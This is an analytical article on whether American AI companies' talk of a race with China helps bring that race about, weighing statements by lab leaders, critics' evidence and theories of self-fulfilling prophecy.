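# Whether AI companies' talk of a race with China helps create the race

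## What American AI companies have said about China, and what a self-fulfilling race would be

Since at least 2017, executives of American artificial intelligence companies have told US officials and the public that the United States is in a contest with China to build the most powerful AI, and that it has to win. Critics say this talk misdescribes what China is doing and may help create the contest the executives warn of. Defenders say the rivalry exists regardless of what anyone says about it, and that everyone is safer if democracies stay ahead. The dispute affects, among other things, how fast American companies build AI and whether the US and Chinese governments could agree on any limits.

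The dispute centers on the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Much of the talk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The usual Chinese term is looser. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical 2026 history of the race idea. A Chinese official who uses the term may therefore not mean what a Silicon Valley executive means by AGI.

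Race rhetoric is public talk that presents AI as a contest with China that one side will win and the other will lose. It goes beyond ordinary complaints about foreign competition, since carmakers also want to beat their Chinese rivals but don't suggest that the runner-up will lose its independence. The people who use this language most seriously think AI is different because it could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals. If such a lead is possible, second place has almost no value and a few months can decide everything. Without one, two countries can both do well out of AI at different speeds, much as countries did out of electricity.

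### The statements, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American speakers have cited the 2030 date ever since.

That same year Sam Altman, a cofounder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", named after the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. The story comes from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed for the website Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure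 Billions From US Government*. Transformer reports that one official concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch." The account describes a private meeting and was published nine years later, so it is weaker evidence than anything Altman has signed. If it is accurate, it is the clearest case on record of a lab leader claiming that China already had a crash program to build AGI.

Most of the public statements that Transformer collected from the next few years came from companies with other products to protect or sell. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that if the country restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million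 Defense Department deal in 2022. Neither warning depended on AGI, since Zuckerberg was talking about markets and Wang about weapons.

AGI became the focus of the discussion about China in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called Situational Awareness. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it first "a decisive military advantage". He compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He concluded that "the United States must win."

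Aschenbrenner's picture of China at the time was much milder. American companies had made "a much bigger bet on AI and scaling" than any Chinese effort, he wrote, and Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. He thought the danger would come "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", and he expected the Chinese Communist Party to do so as it watched the AI boom, with its soaring revenue, companies worth ten trillion dollars and trillion-dollar computing clusters. He also wanted America to build clusters on that scale, so he was recommending one of the things he expected to alert Beijing. But he thought Beijing would take notice in any case and that America should plan for it.

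The idea of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Altman had reportedly warned of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017. Within eight years of that warning, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American one for AGI.

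Altman made his own case in a Washington Post op-ed on July 25, 2024, the opening of which AllSides reproduced as *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024). He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits, or authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench and extend their power: "There is no third option." As evidence, he cited China's 2030 goal and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) lists the op-ed's four requests: security against theft, many more data centers and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and global governance, for which Altman suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Press coverage focused mainly on the contest, which was only part of the op-ed. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure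 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) described it as a plan for one kind of AI to prevail over another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was making a related case for a democratic lead in his own essays. By December, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) described Altman as looking to the incoming president for help in the race.

Wang was blunter. On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post, which Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, quoted in full: "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." The accompanying letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, described "a new kind of technological arms race" and put the Chinese government's spending on AI implementation and adoption at about ten times the American government's. Wang gave no source for the figure. The letter's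 first of five requests was that Washington shift its AI money toward compute (the chips and computing time that AI models need) and toward data, which Scale sells. The letter does not mention AGI. In testimony to a House committee that April, Wang (2025) was still urging steps to "stay ahead of China".

The fullest document of the period is the one that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House on March 13, in answer to a request for ideas for a national AI plan. The words China, Chinese, PRC and CCP occur about 35 times in its fifteen pages. OpenAI made five sets of proposals and tied each of them to the rivalry:

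- Washington should shield AI companies from state laws, because those laws are easier to enforce against American firms than against Chinese ones.
- Export rules should bar China from American AI systems and win the rest of the world's custom for them.
- Courts and lawmakers should let companies train models on copyrighted material, since Chinese developers will do so regardless. If Americans cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over."
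- Government should help finance data centers and power lines, or the money will flow to projects backed by the CCP.
- Federal agencies should adopt AI faster, because China has ambitious targets for doing so.

Some of these arguments are reasonable. A California law does bind OpenAI more tightly than it binds a company in Hangzhou. But in an important sentence near the start, OpenAI wrote that America's AI sector was approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030." China's published goal was leadership in AI. By mentioning that goal alongside AGI, OpenAI suggested that China was also racing to build AGI, but it offered no evidence that the Chinese state was trying to do so. Its main example was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI itself judged "at best on par with several US models".

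### The government's version

Four months later the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its epigraph is a statement by Trump that the country must hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Asia Times quotes its first line as "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", which is followed by a comparison with the space race. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the United States must win the AI race" to keep its economic and military lead, according to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

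Companies and officials borrowed from each other, although the sequence looks like companies persuading officials. OpenAI opened its March submission with a quotation from Trump's January 2025 executive order on "America's global dominance". Officials had talked this way for years. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions as he tried to bring technology companies into military work, and in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans." But many of the commission's members came from industry, including its chair, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who helped present the 2025 plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI, as Transformer points out. Because so many people have moved between industry and government, matching phrases are weak evidence of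 which side used them first.

By September 2026, Trump was using the race with China to argue against calls for caution from the heads of AI labs. On September 12, Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on September 13 Trump blamed such warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". On September 22, he declared that the United States would keep racing for global leadership, according to *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026).

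### What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applies an old sociological idea to talk like Altman's, arguing that it "creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition". *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's story is "performative" and makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

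The term comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which the sociologist Robert K. Merton defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behavior "which makes the originally false conception come true." In his parable, set in 1932, a false rumor spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their money. Another of his examples is much closer to an AI race. Two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called "a reign of error".

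*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives a later and stricter account that is more useful for testing a particular case. It sets out three steps: X believes that Y has some property, X acts on the belief, and that action causes Y to acquire the property. The people involved must also mistakenly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. In what Biggs calls reactive conflict, X thinks Y is aggressive and attacks, so Y attacks back. The rival explanation is that Y was aggressive from the start and X simply noticed. The two cases can look identical from the outside, but if X had believed something else, Y would have behaved differently in the first case and the same in the second.

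Merton mentions the opposite case in a footnote, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behavior so that the prediction fails. This is roughly what the companies intend when they warn that China may overtake America. They want people to hear the warning and build faster, so that China does not overtake. The critics object to a different prediction that accompanies this one, that China is racing for AGI. A single speech could help prevent China from overtaking America and also lead China to race for AGI.

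### Five links that evidence could break

Applied to AI, the charge comes apart into five claims.

1. The statement was false or exaggerated when the speaker made it. Everything depends on which statement. That China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 is published policy. That the Chinese state was running a crash program for AGI is another matter, and Chinese plans, budgets and allocations of compute from the time can bear it out or not. Aschenbrenner's forecast is harder to grade, since he conceded that the effort had not begun. Biggs's wording helps here: a belief need not be false, only arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have led to a different reality.

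2. The statement moved US policy. It isn't enough that officials used the same words. They must have done something that they would otherwise not have done, or done it sooner or on a larger scale.

3. Beijing noticed. Chinese officials, state media or company heads should be on record reacting to what Americans said about the race, or to policies that Americans justified by it.

4. Beijing responded by racing. This requires a change in Chinese conduct, after the American one and because of it, toward the prize the Americans had named. More spending on factory robots would not qualify. More spending on domestic chips might, depending on what the chips are for.

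5. Cooperation on safety shrank. This one can hold even if the fourth fails. If American officials will not sit down with Chinese ones because they believe in a race, the loss is real whether or not China ever joins it.

The companies' talk could affect China by more than one route. Chinese leaders can read the Washington Post, so what the companies say could influence them directly, without first changing American policy. Or they could ignore the talk and respond to what the United States does, above all to the export controls it widened in October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips. In that case, the companies' talk would matter only to the extent that it helped produce the controls.

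Critics who call the race self-fulfilling are claiming that there would have been less racing if the labs had spoken differently. They do not have to show that there would have been none. A fair comparison keeps most other things the same. OpenAI still releases ChatGPT, investors still put in large sums and China still has its 2017 plan, but Altman argues for data centers by saying they will cure diseases, and nobody buys an advertisement about a war. If ChatGPT alone would have alarmed Beijing just as much, the talk made little difference.

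Biggs raises another problem with Merton's main example, racial discrimination in American schooling. White Americans may have denied Black children good schools because they believed those children were less able, or the belief may have been a rationalization for hatred and fear. If it was a rationalization, changing the belief would have changed nothing. The same doubt applies to the labs. OpenAI would surely have wanted cheap power and lenient copyright law even if it had thought China wasn't competing, so its beliefs about China probably explain little of its own conduct. Such beliefs may explain more of what legislators and presidents did, because they were the people the labs had to convince.

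September 2026 provided something close to a small experiment on the second link. Three of the best-known figures in American AI publicly favored slowing down, and within ten days the president had twice reaffirmed the race. Ten days is a short time to judge by, and a belief can persist after the people who spread it change their minds. Merton's depositors would have kept queuing even if the man who started the rumor had taken it back. Still, the episode counts against the simplest form of the charge, that Washington races because the labs tell it to.

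## The critics' argument that race talk helps create the race

The critics' argument predates most of the statements it targets. In November 2017, a few months after China announced its goal for 2030, two Cambridge researchers wrote a conference paper about the dangers of describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of danger that people still tend to confuse: the dangers of the rhetoric, of an actual race, and of somebody winning it.

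Talk of a race with China can do harm even if neither country is racing, because officials who believe it may drop a safety rule or turn down an invitation to talk. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between states more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that winning could also be harmful, since an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home, and a winner who failed to control the technology would lose along with everyone else.

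Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the talk reflected "real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they worried that the talk would add to that rivalry, and looked for other ways of describing AI development that might encourage countries to work together.

### Which race is the fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh later put it more bluntly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that Springer published in a 2026 collection. He wrote that the idea of an American-Chinese contest to dominate the world started out as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. Ó hÉigeartaigh reasoned that a race requires two sides that both want to win, and that nearly all the people who promote the strong version of this one are in the West.

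His argument is fairly narrow. In a sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says US-linked actors have "almost entirely constructed" the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance. He can hold that view and still accept that Chinese and American companies compete hard.

Another argument in the same paper gets less attention and doesn't depend on what China wants. Some people in each country want to win a race to AGI because they expect it to bring a durable advantage over all other nations. Others find that fantastical but still want to stay ahead in an important technology, so they support many of the same measures. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this disagreement about the stakes is itself destabilizing. He asks whether mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would perish,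 could have worked if decision makers had disagreed wildly about what a nuclear weapon does.

The Trump administration has described the race as one for market share. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". But a Chinese official who reads that America is racing for "global dominance" can't easily tell whether that means chip sales or superintelligence.

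In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued instead that there is a race to AGI, but that it is "being run between U.S. companies", which use the specter of Chinese AGI to justify it. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, that its leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there are no signs of Manhattan Project-style investment there.

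This version of the argument can be correct even if Chinese leaders do nothing in response to American talk of a race, or never hear it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be racing one another for customers, staff and investors, and would mention China when somebody proposed to slow them down. The complaint is about how American companies escape restraint. It doesn't strictly describe a self-fulfilling prophecy, because China never has to become the rival the companies predict.

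In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China isn't a race and that it isn't worth running. Someone who rejects the first claim could still accept the second. The historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono are among the contributors to a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the race story's power lies less in its accuracy than in its ability to become self-fulfilling. This claim is hard to disprove, because no finding about China's original intentions would count against it.

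### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race on little evidence. The top recommendation in its annual list to Congress was a new proposal for a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability." One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg has also advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir, and later became an under secretary of state.

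On the day the report came out, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI and geopolitics, went through its 793 pages and 344 endnotes looking for the evidence behind Helberg's statement. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. None showed that China was racing to build it. Helberg did not reply to a request for comment.

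Lovely then returned to the 2017 Chinese plan that Americans often cite. It set a target of one trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by 2030, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in 2024 money. That was a little above a commercial forecast for the Chinese AI market in 2030 ($155 billion) and below the forecast for the American one ($224 billion). To Lovely, the target looked like an ordinary ambition for industrial growth. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double income per person in a single year, and anyone who expected that would have set a much higher target.

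The report also contained basic mistakes. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model. In one sentence, it defined AGI both as AI that is as good as or better than people in every area and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. With two different definitions, Congress would have had trouble knowing what it was paying for. The errors raise doubts about how careful the commission was, but they have no bearing on what China was doing.

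One reader objected that a plan from 2017 reveals almost nothing about what Chinese leaders privately intended in late 2024, after nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI. Lovely agreed that the plan was not the best guide, but answered that the commission's failure to find any evidence was itself fairly convincing evidence. That answer would be stronger if the commission had clearly looked, but its report hardly mentions AGI outside its own recommendation, which suggests that nobody tried.

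Lovely was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing. The episode establishes that an official American body called for a crash program without showing that China had one, but not that AI companies gave the body the idea. Lovely noticed that a week earlier OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told a Washington think tank that America faced a "compute gap", which sounds a lot like the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The similar wording and close timing only suggest a connection.

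### Who gains from the story

Many critics ask who benefits when Washington believes in a race. Transformer has collected the longest list of answers.

Some of the beneficiaries sell to the military, including Palantir and Scale AI, which both cited China as they pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The department's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Others wanted fewer rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The following year a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the Chinese threat, while its chief executive argued against a patchwork of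 state laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

Leopold Aschenbrenner has done well too. Shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers, which his proposed build-out would need. By May 2026 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

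In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the claim that slowing down would hand the race to China "a self-serving con". He notes that its loudest supporters have a financial stake in AI's uninterrupted growth.

But none of this shows that the claim is false. A roofer who says that your roof leaks will be paid if you believe it, but the roof may still be leaking, so the sensible thing is to check. A speaker's interest is a reason to give their word less weight. If their word was all you had, you are back where you started, with no new reason to believe the opposite. Aschenbrenner's fund is also what you would expect from someone who sincerely believed the essay.

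A speaker's interest in the outcome matters most when the speaker knows things the audience can't check. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison works for claims about what the next American model will do, since OpenAI knows more about that than Congress does, but less well for claims about Chinese intentions, on which OpenAI has no special knowledge. If Altman did tell intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese AGI project, they were better informed than he was, and they weren't persuaded.

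Companies with different interests also draw opposite conclusions about how America can win the race. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which would like to sell chips to those competitors, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." This suggests that companies can use the race to justify almost any request. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America made this point to Transformer, saying that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

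The critics also have interests of their own. Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI guardrails. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which once gave OpenAI $30 million. Coefficient Giving also funded two of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's policy of containing China. Transformer disclosed this. The funding does not refute Transformer's argument, just as Andreessen's investments do not refute his.

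### What Washington did with it

The critics' best evidence is about how the story spreads from companies to government. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses connected loosely regulated AI with American values, and that several senators then did the same. One speaker cautioned the Senate against "adopting the Chinese model approach" to regulation. That speaker was using China as an example of how not to regulate, which is different from claiming that the US is in a race with China to AGI. The study also shows only that senators repeated an idea, which they may do without voting any differently.

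The export controls of October 2022 are a better example of a belief changing government policy. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, describes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* how officials in 2021 and 2022 first worried about misuse of advanced AI in general. Their concern then narrowed to China and the advantages it might gain by reaching AGI first, which led to the controls.

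However, the timing counts against blaming the labs' public statements for the controls, which came out a month before ChatGPT and well before Altman's op-ed or Aschenbrenner's essay. According to Wired's reporting, which Transformer cites, the key work came from a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Executives such as Dario Amodei also argued for tighter controls, but only after people with no commercial interest had done so.

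In January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. R1 may have helped to defend the revocation, but it cannot have caused it.

Washington's later conduct is also evidence against the idea that belief in a race drives everything it does. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Hyams sees bad faith, arguing that officials who truly feared China "would not be arming" it. A third explanation fits at least as well. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China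 a reason to build its own, so for him the sales are a way of winning the race.

The article in Transformer drew on a forthcoming paper, which has since appeared as a preprint titled *When the Chips Are Down*, dated 28 April 2026. It is by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu (who wrote the article), Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim (Transformer's editor). *When the Chips Are Down* traces how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to advance its policies, from export controls and military partnerships to lighter regulation. This method is good for showing who said what, who moved into which job and what they asked for, but it can't show on its own what officials would have done if the companies had kept quiet. The preprint, the article in Transformer, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and the piece in The Wire China also have overlapping authors, so their agreement shouldn't count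 as four separate findings.

### Beijing as a second audience

Grace Werner's 2024 essay in Palladium argues that talk meant for Washington could start a race in China. Werner observes that the labs and their investors write for American regulators and national security officials, but that China "is an audience too."

If Chinese leaders believe what they read, they will think that whoever leads in AI will hold a permanent advantage over everyone else, that China is behind, and that the Americans intend to keep it there. Werner sees two logical responses. China could put everything into catching up, by theft if necessary, or it could try to stop AI development, perhaps by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. Americans would then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right to hurry. The companies can't really fix this with better wording,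 because the premise that persuades a senator to fund data centers would also frighten Chinese leaders.

The reasoning is good, but Werner's evidence shows little about how Beijing reacts to American speeches and op-eds. Werner cites China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024, but presents both as retaliation for American trade and export policy. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, so Beijing was subsidizing chips long before OpenAI wrote about democratic AI. Werner also concedes that the spread of AI methods and China's large pool of talent matter far more than American rhetoric to whether China catches up.

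Transformer has one piece of direct testimony, from Sacks of New America (no relation to David Sacks), who was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is secondhand and concerns a government document, but it describes a more modest mechanism than Werner's, and perhaps a more believable one. Race talk only has to make the cautious people around China's leaders lose arguments, even if the leaders themselves never come to believe in superintelligence.

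The critics have the least evidence for their claim that hearing about a race leads a country to join one. Rendall and colleagues write that even if China isn't racing now, it "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold", but they cite only Werner's essay for this. They also judge, in October 2026, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." By then Americans had been talking about a race for nine years. If the critics are right about China, that talk has not yet drawn it into a race, and their argument that it could is itself a forecast.

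The critics can reasonably reply that the talk was mostly about market share and weapons until 2024, and that large states take years to change direction. Still, the strongest evidence for calling the race a fiction is also evidence that talking about it hasn't yet created the real race they most fear.

Hyams suggests that American labs could speed China up by building better models, even if their executives never mentioned China again. Many Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the stronger one is often American. "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down," he writes.

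Werner accepts that companies would be right to raise the alarm if Beijing were fully committed to AI and Washington were lagging behind. In August 2024, Werner thought the opposite was true, with China about a year behind on public benchmarks. Werner also shares the belief that makes the companies' warnings urgent, that AI is too powerful to let a rival get ahead.

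## The companies' argument that the race is real and a democratic lead is safer

The companies start from a belief that Werner shares, which is that powerful AI will bring military and economic power to whoever has it. They argue that an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it to repress its own people and coerce others. In their view, Chinese labs will keep building AI whatever Americans say about them, so keeping quiet would not end the race. They also argue that if democracies were comfortably ahead, they would have time to make the technology safe.

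Dario Amodei has set out the fullest version of this argument and has been revising it in public since 2024. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing legal speed limits on AI development, though he still wanted to keep chips from China.

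### What a lead would give its holder

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 just after DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors, explains why chips matter to his argument. AI models improve fairly smoothly as companies spend more on training, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less. When a new method halves the cost of a $10 million model, the company could save $5 million, but in practice it spends the full $10 million on a better model. Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year and thought DeepSeek's savings were roughly on that trend, so he did not expect cheaper training to let China do without chips. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

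Amodei then described two possible worlds. In the first, China gets millions of chips, and both countries have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubted that this balance would last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and has a large industrial base. In the second, China cannot get the chips, and only the United States and its allies have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In a footnote he added that everyone should share in AI's medical and scientific benefits, and that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

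Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published in May, uses Claude Mythos Preview as an example. This model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic had given it to selected partners in April, and the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

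Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves but complains that nobody has defined the lead they are supposed to keep. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more energy and more factories that use AI. Drones need minerals, components, engineers and trained military units, which a higher benchmark score does not supply. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a test, can defeat the other side's countermeasures and will survive the next model release. Even the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in 2025 that the United States needed a "metric for winning" (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, 2025).

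Anthropic has part of an answer. It wants America's best models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028, and it distinguishes four areas of competition: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their sales abroad and each country's political stability as the economy changes. It ranks capability first but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply, which is much of Bauschard's point. In his DeepSeek essay, Amodei feared that China's industrial strength would prevail if the two countries had equally good AI, so America would need better models to compensate. That argument is coherent, but neither he nor Anthropic has estimated how many months ahead America's models would have to be to offset China's industrial strength.

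Mythos Preview does better on Bauschard's questions than the drones do. An attacker with such a model could break into systems that the defenders had not yet repaired, but this advantage would shrink as the defenders made repairs or got a similar model.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won, and prefers to describe a continuing contest. Yet in its favorable scenario for 2028, America's lead attracts allies and talent, which extend the lead, and Anthropic hopes to "lock in" the advantage. If leads grow that way, a large enough lead would be hard to distinguish from crossing a finish line.

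### Who would misuse it

The case against a Chinese lead begins with repression in China. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that powerful AI may remove that need. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and notes that China has sold such technology to other autocrats.

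Critics of Amodei mostly accept this. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of "saber-rattling" but also cites reporting that China uses AI to tighten censorship and predict crime. It is less clear that a government that represses its own people will try to dominate other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's description of China as "currently autocratic" and running "a high-tech surveillance state", but a government can be both without intending to rule other countries. Anthropic's evidence about China's conduct abroad is mainly that China hacks companies and governments and that its military buys AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

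The American military buys AI as well. *Why we (don't) need export control*, a reply to Amodei's DeepSeek essay, points out that Meta and Anthropic had given the US government access to their models for defense work in November 2024. Shultz argues that only the United States currently relies on AI for military dominance, and cites Amodei's June 2026 statement that he did not know whether Claude had played a role in an attack that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

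A defender could reply that Americans can investigate their government, sue it and vote it out, and that Chinese citizens can't. This argument requires only that American leaders be easier to remove, not that they be kinder. It is a good reason to prefer an American lead, but it holds only while those checks work. Rendall and colleagues worry that a monopoly on superintelligence would help a would-be dictator escape them. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* reluctantly prefers an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one, but denies that those are the only two choices.

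### Would China build it anyway?

When Amodei wrote about AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, he thought that stopping or slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). He allowed for a slight slowdown if chip controls first held the autocracies back. Anthropic has reasoned in the same way about companies. In a statement reproduced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), it said that if one lab paused, it "would change who the front-runner is".

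Hardly anyone disputes a modest version of this argument. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dispute the commercial rivalry. China's 2017 plan came before most of the American warnings, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would very probably still be training models if every American executive had kept quiet about China.

But to justify hurrying, the companies often have to show that, whatever America does, someone hostile will soon build AI powerful enough to dominate others. The existence of capable Chinese labs doesn't establish this.

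*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, gives the same reason for continuing to work. Liu expects AI to match Liu's specialized programming skills within a year, and mourns the loss. But Liu writes that other companies' models would improve even if Liu slacked off, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's worries about a career are weak evidence of Chinese state policy, but the post shows how "they will build it anyway" can be true for both sides partly because both believe it. Anyone in that position gains little by stopping alone, though an agreement that bound everyone would change that.

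### Safety in a close contest

Anthropic argues that a lead makes AI safer mostly by reducing competitive pressure. When Chinese models are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries have more reason to release products before testing them properly, and governments become reluctant to regulate for fear of losing ground. A bigger gap makes delays less risky.

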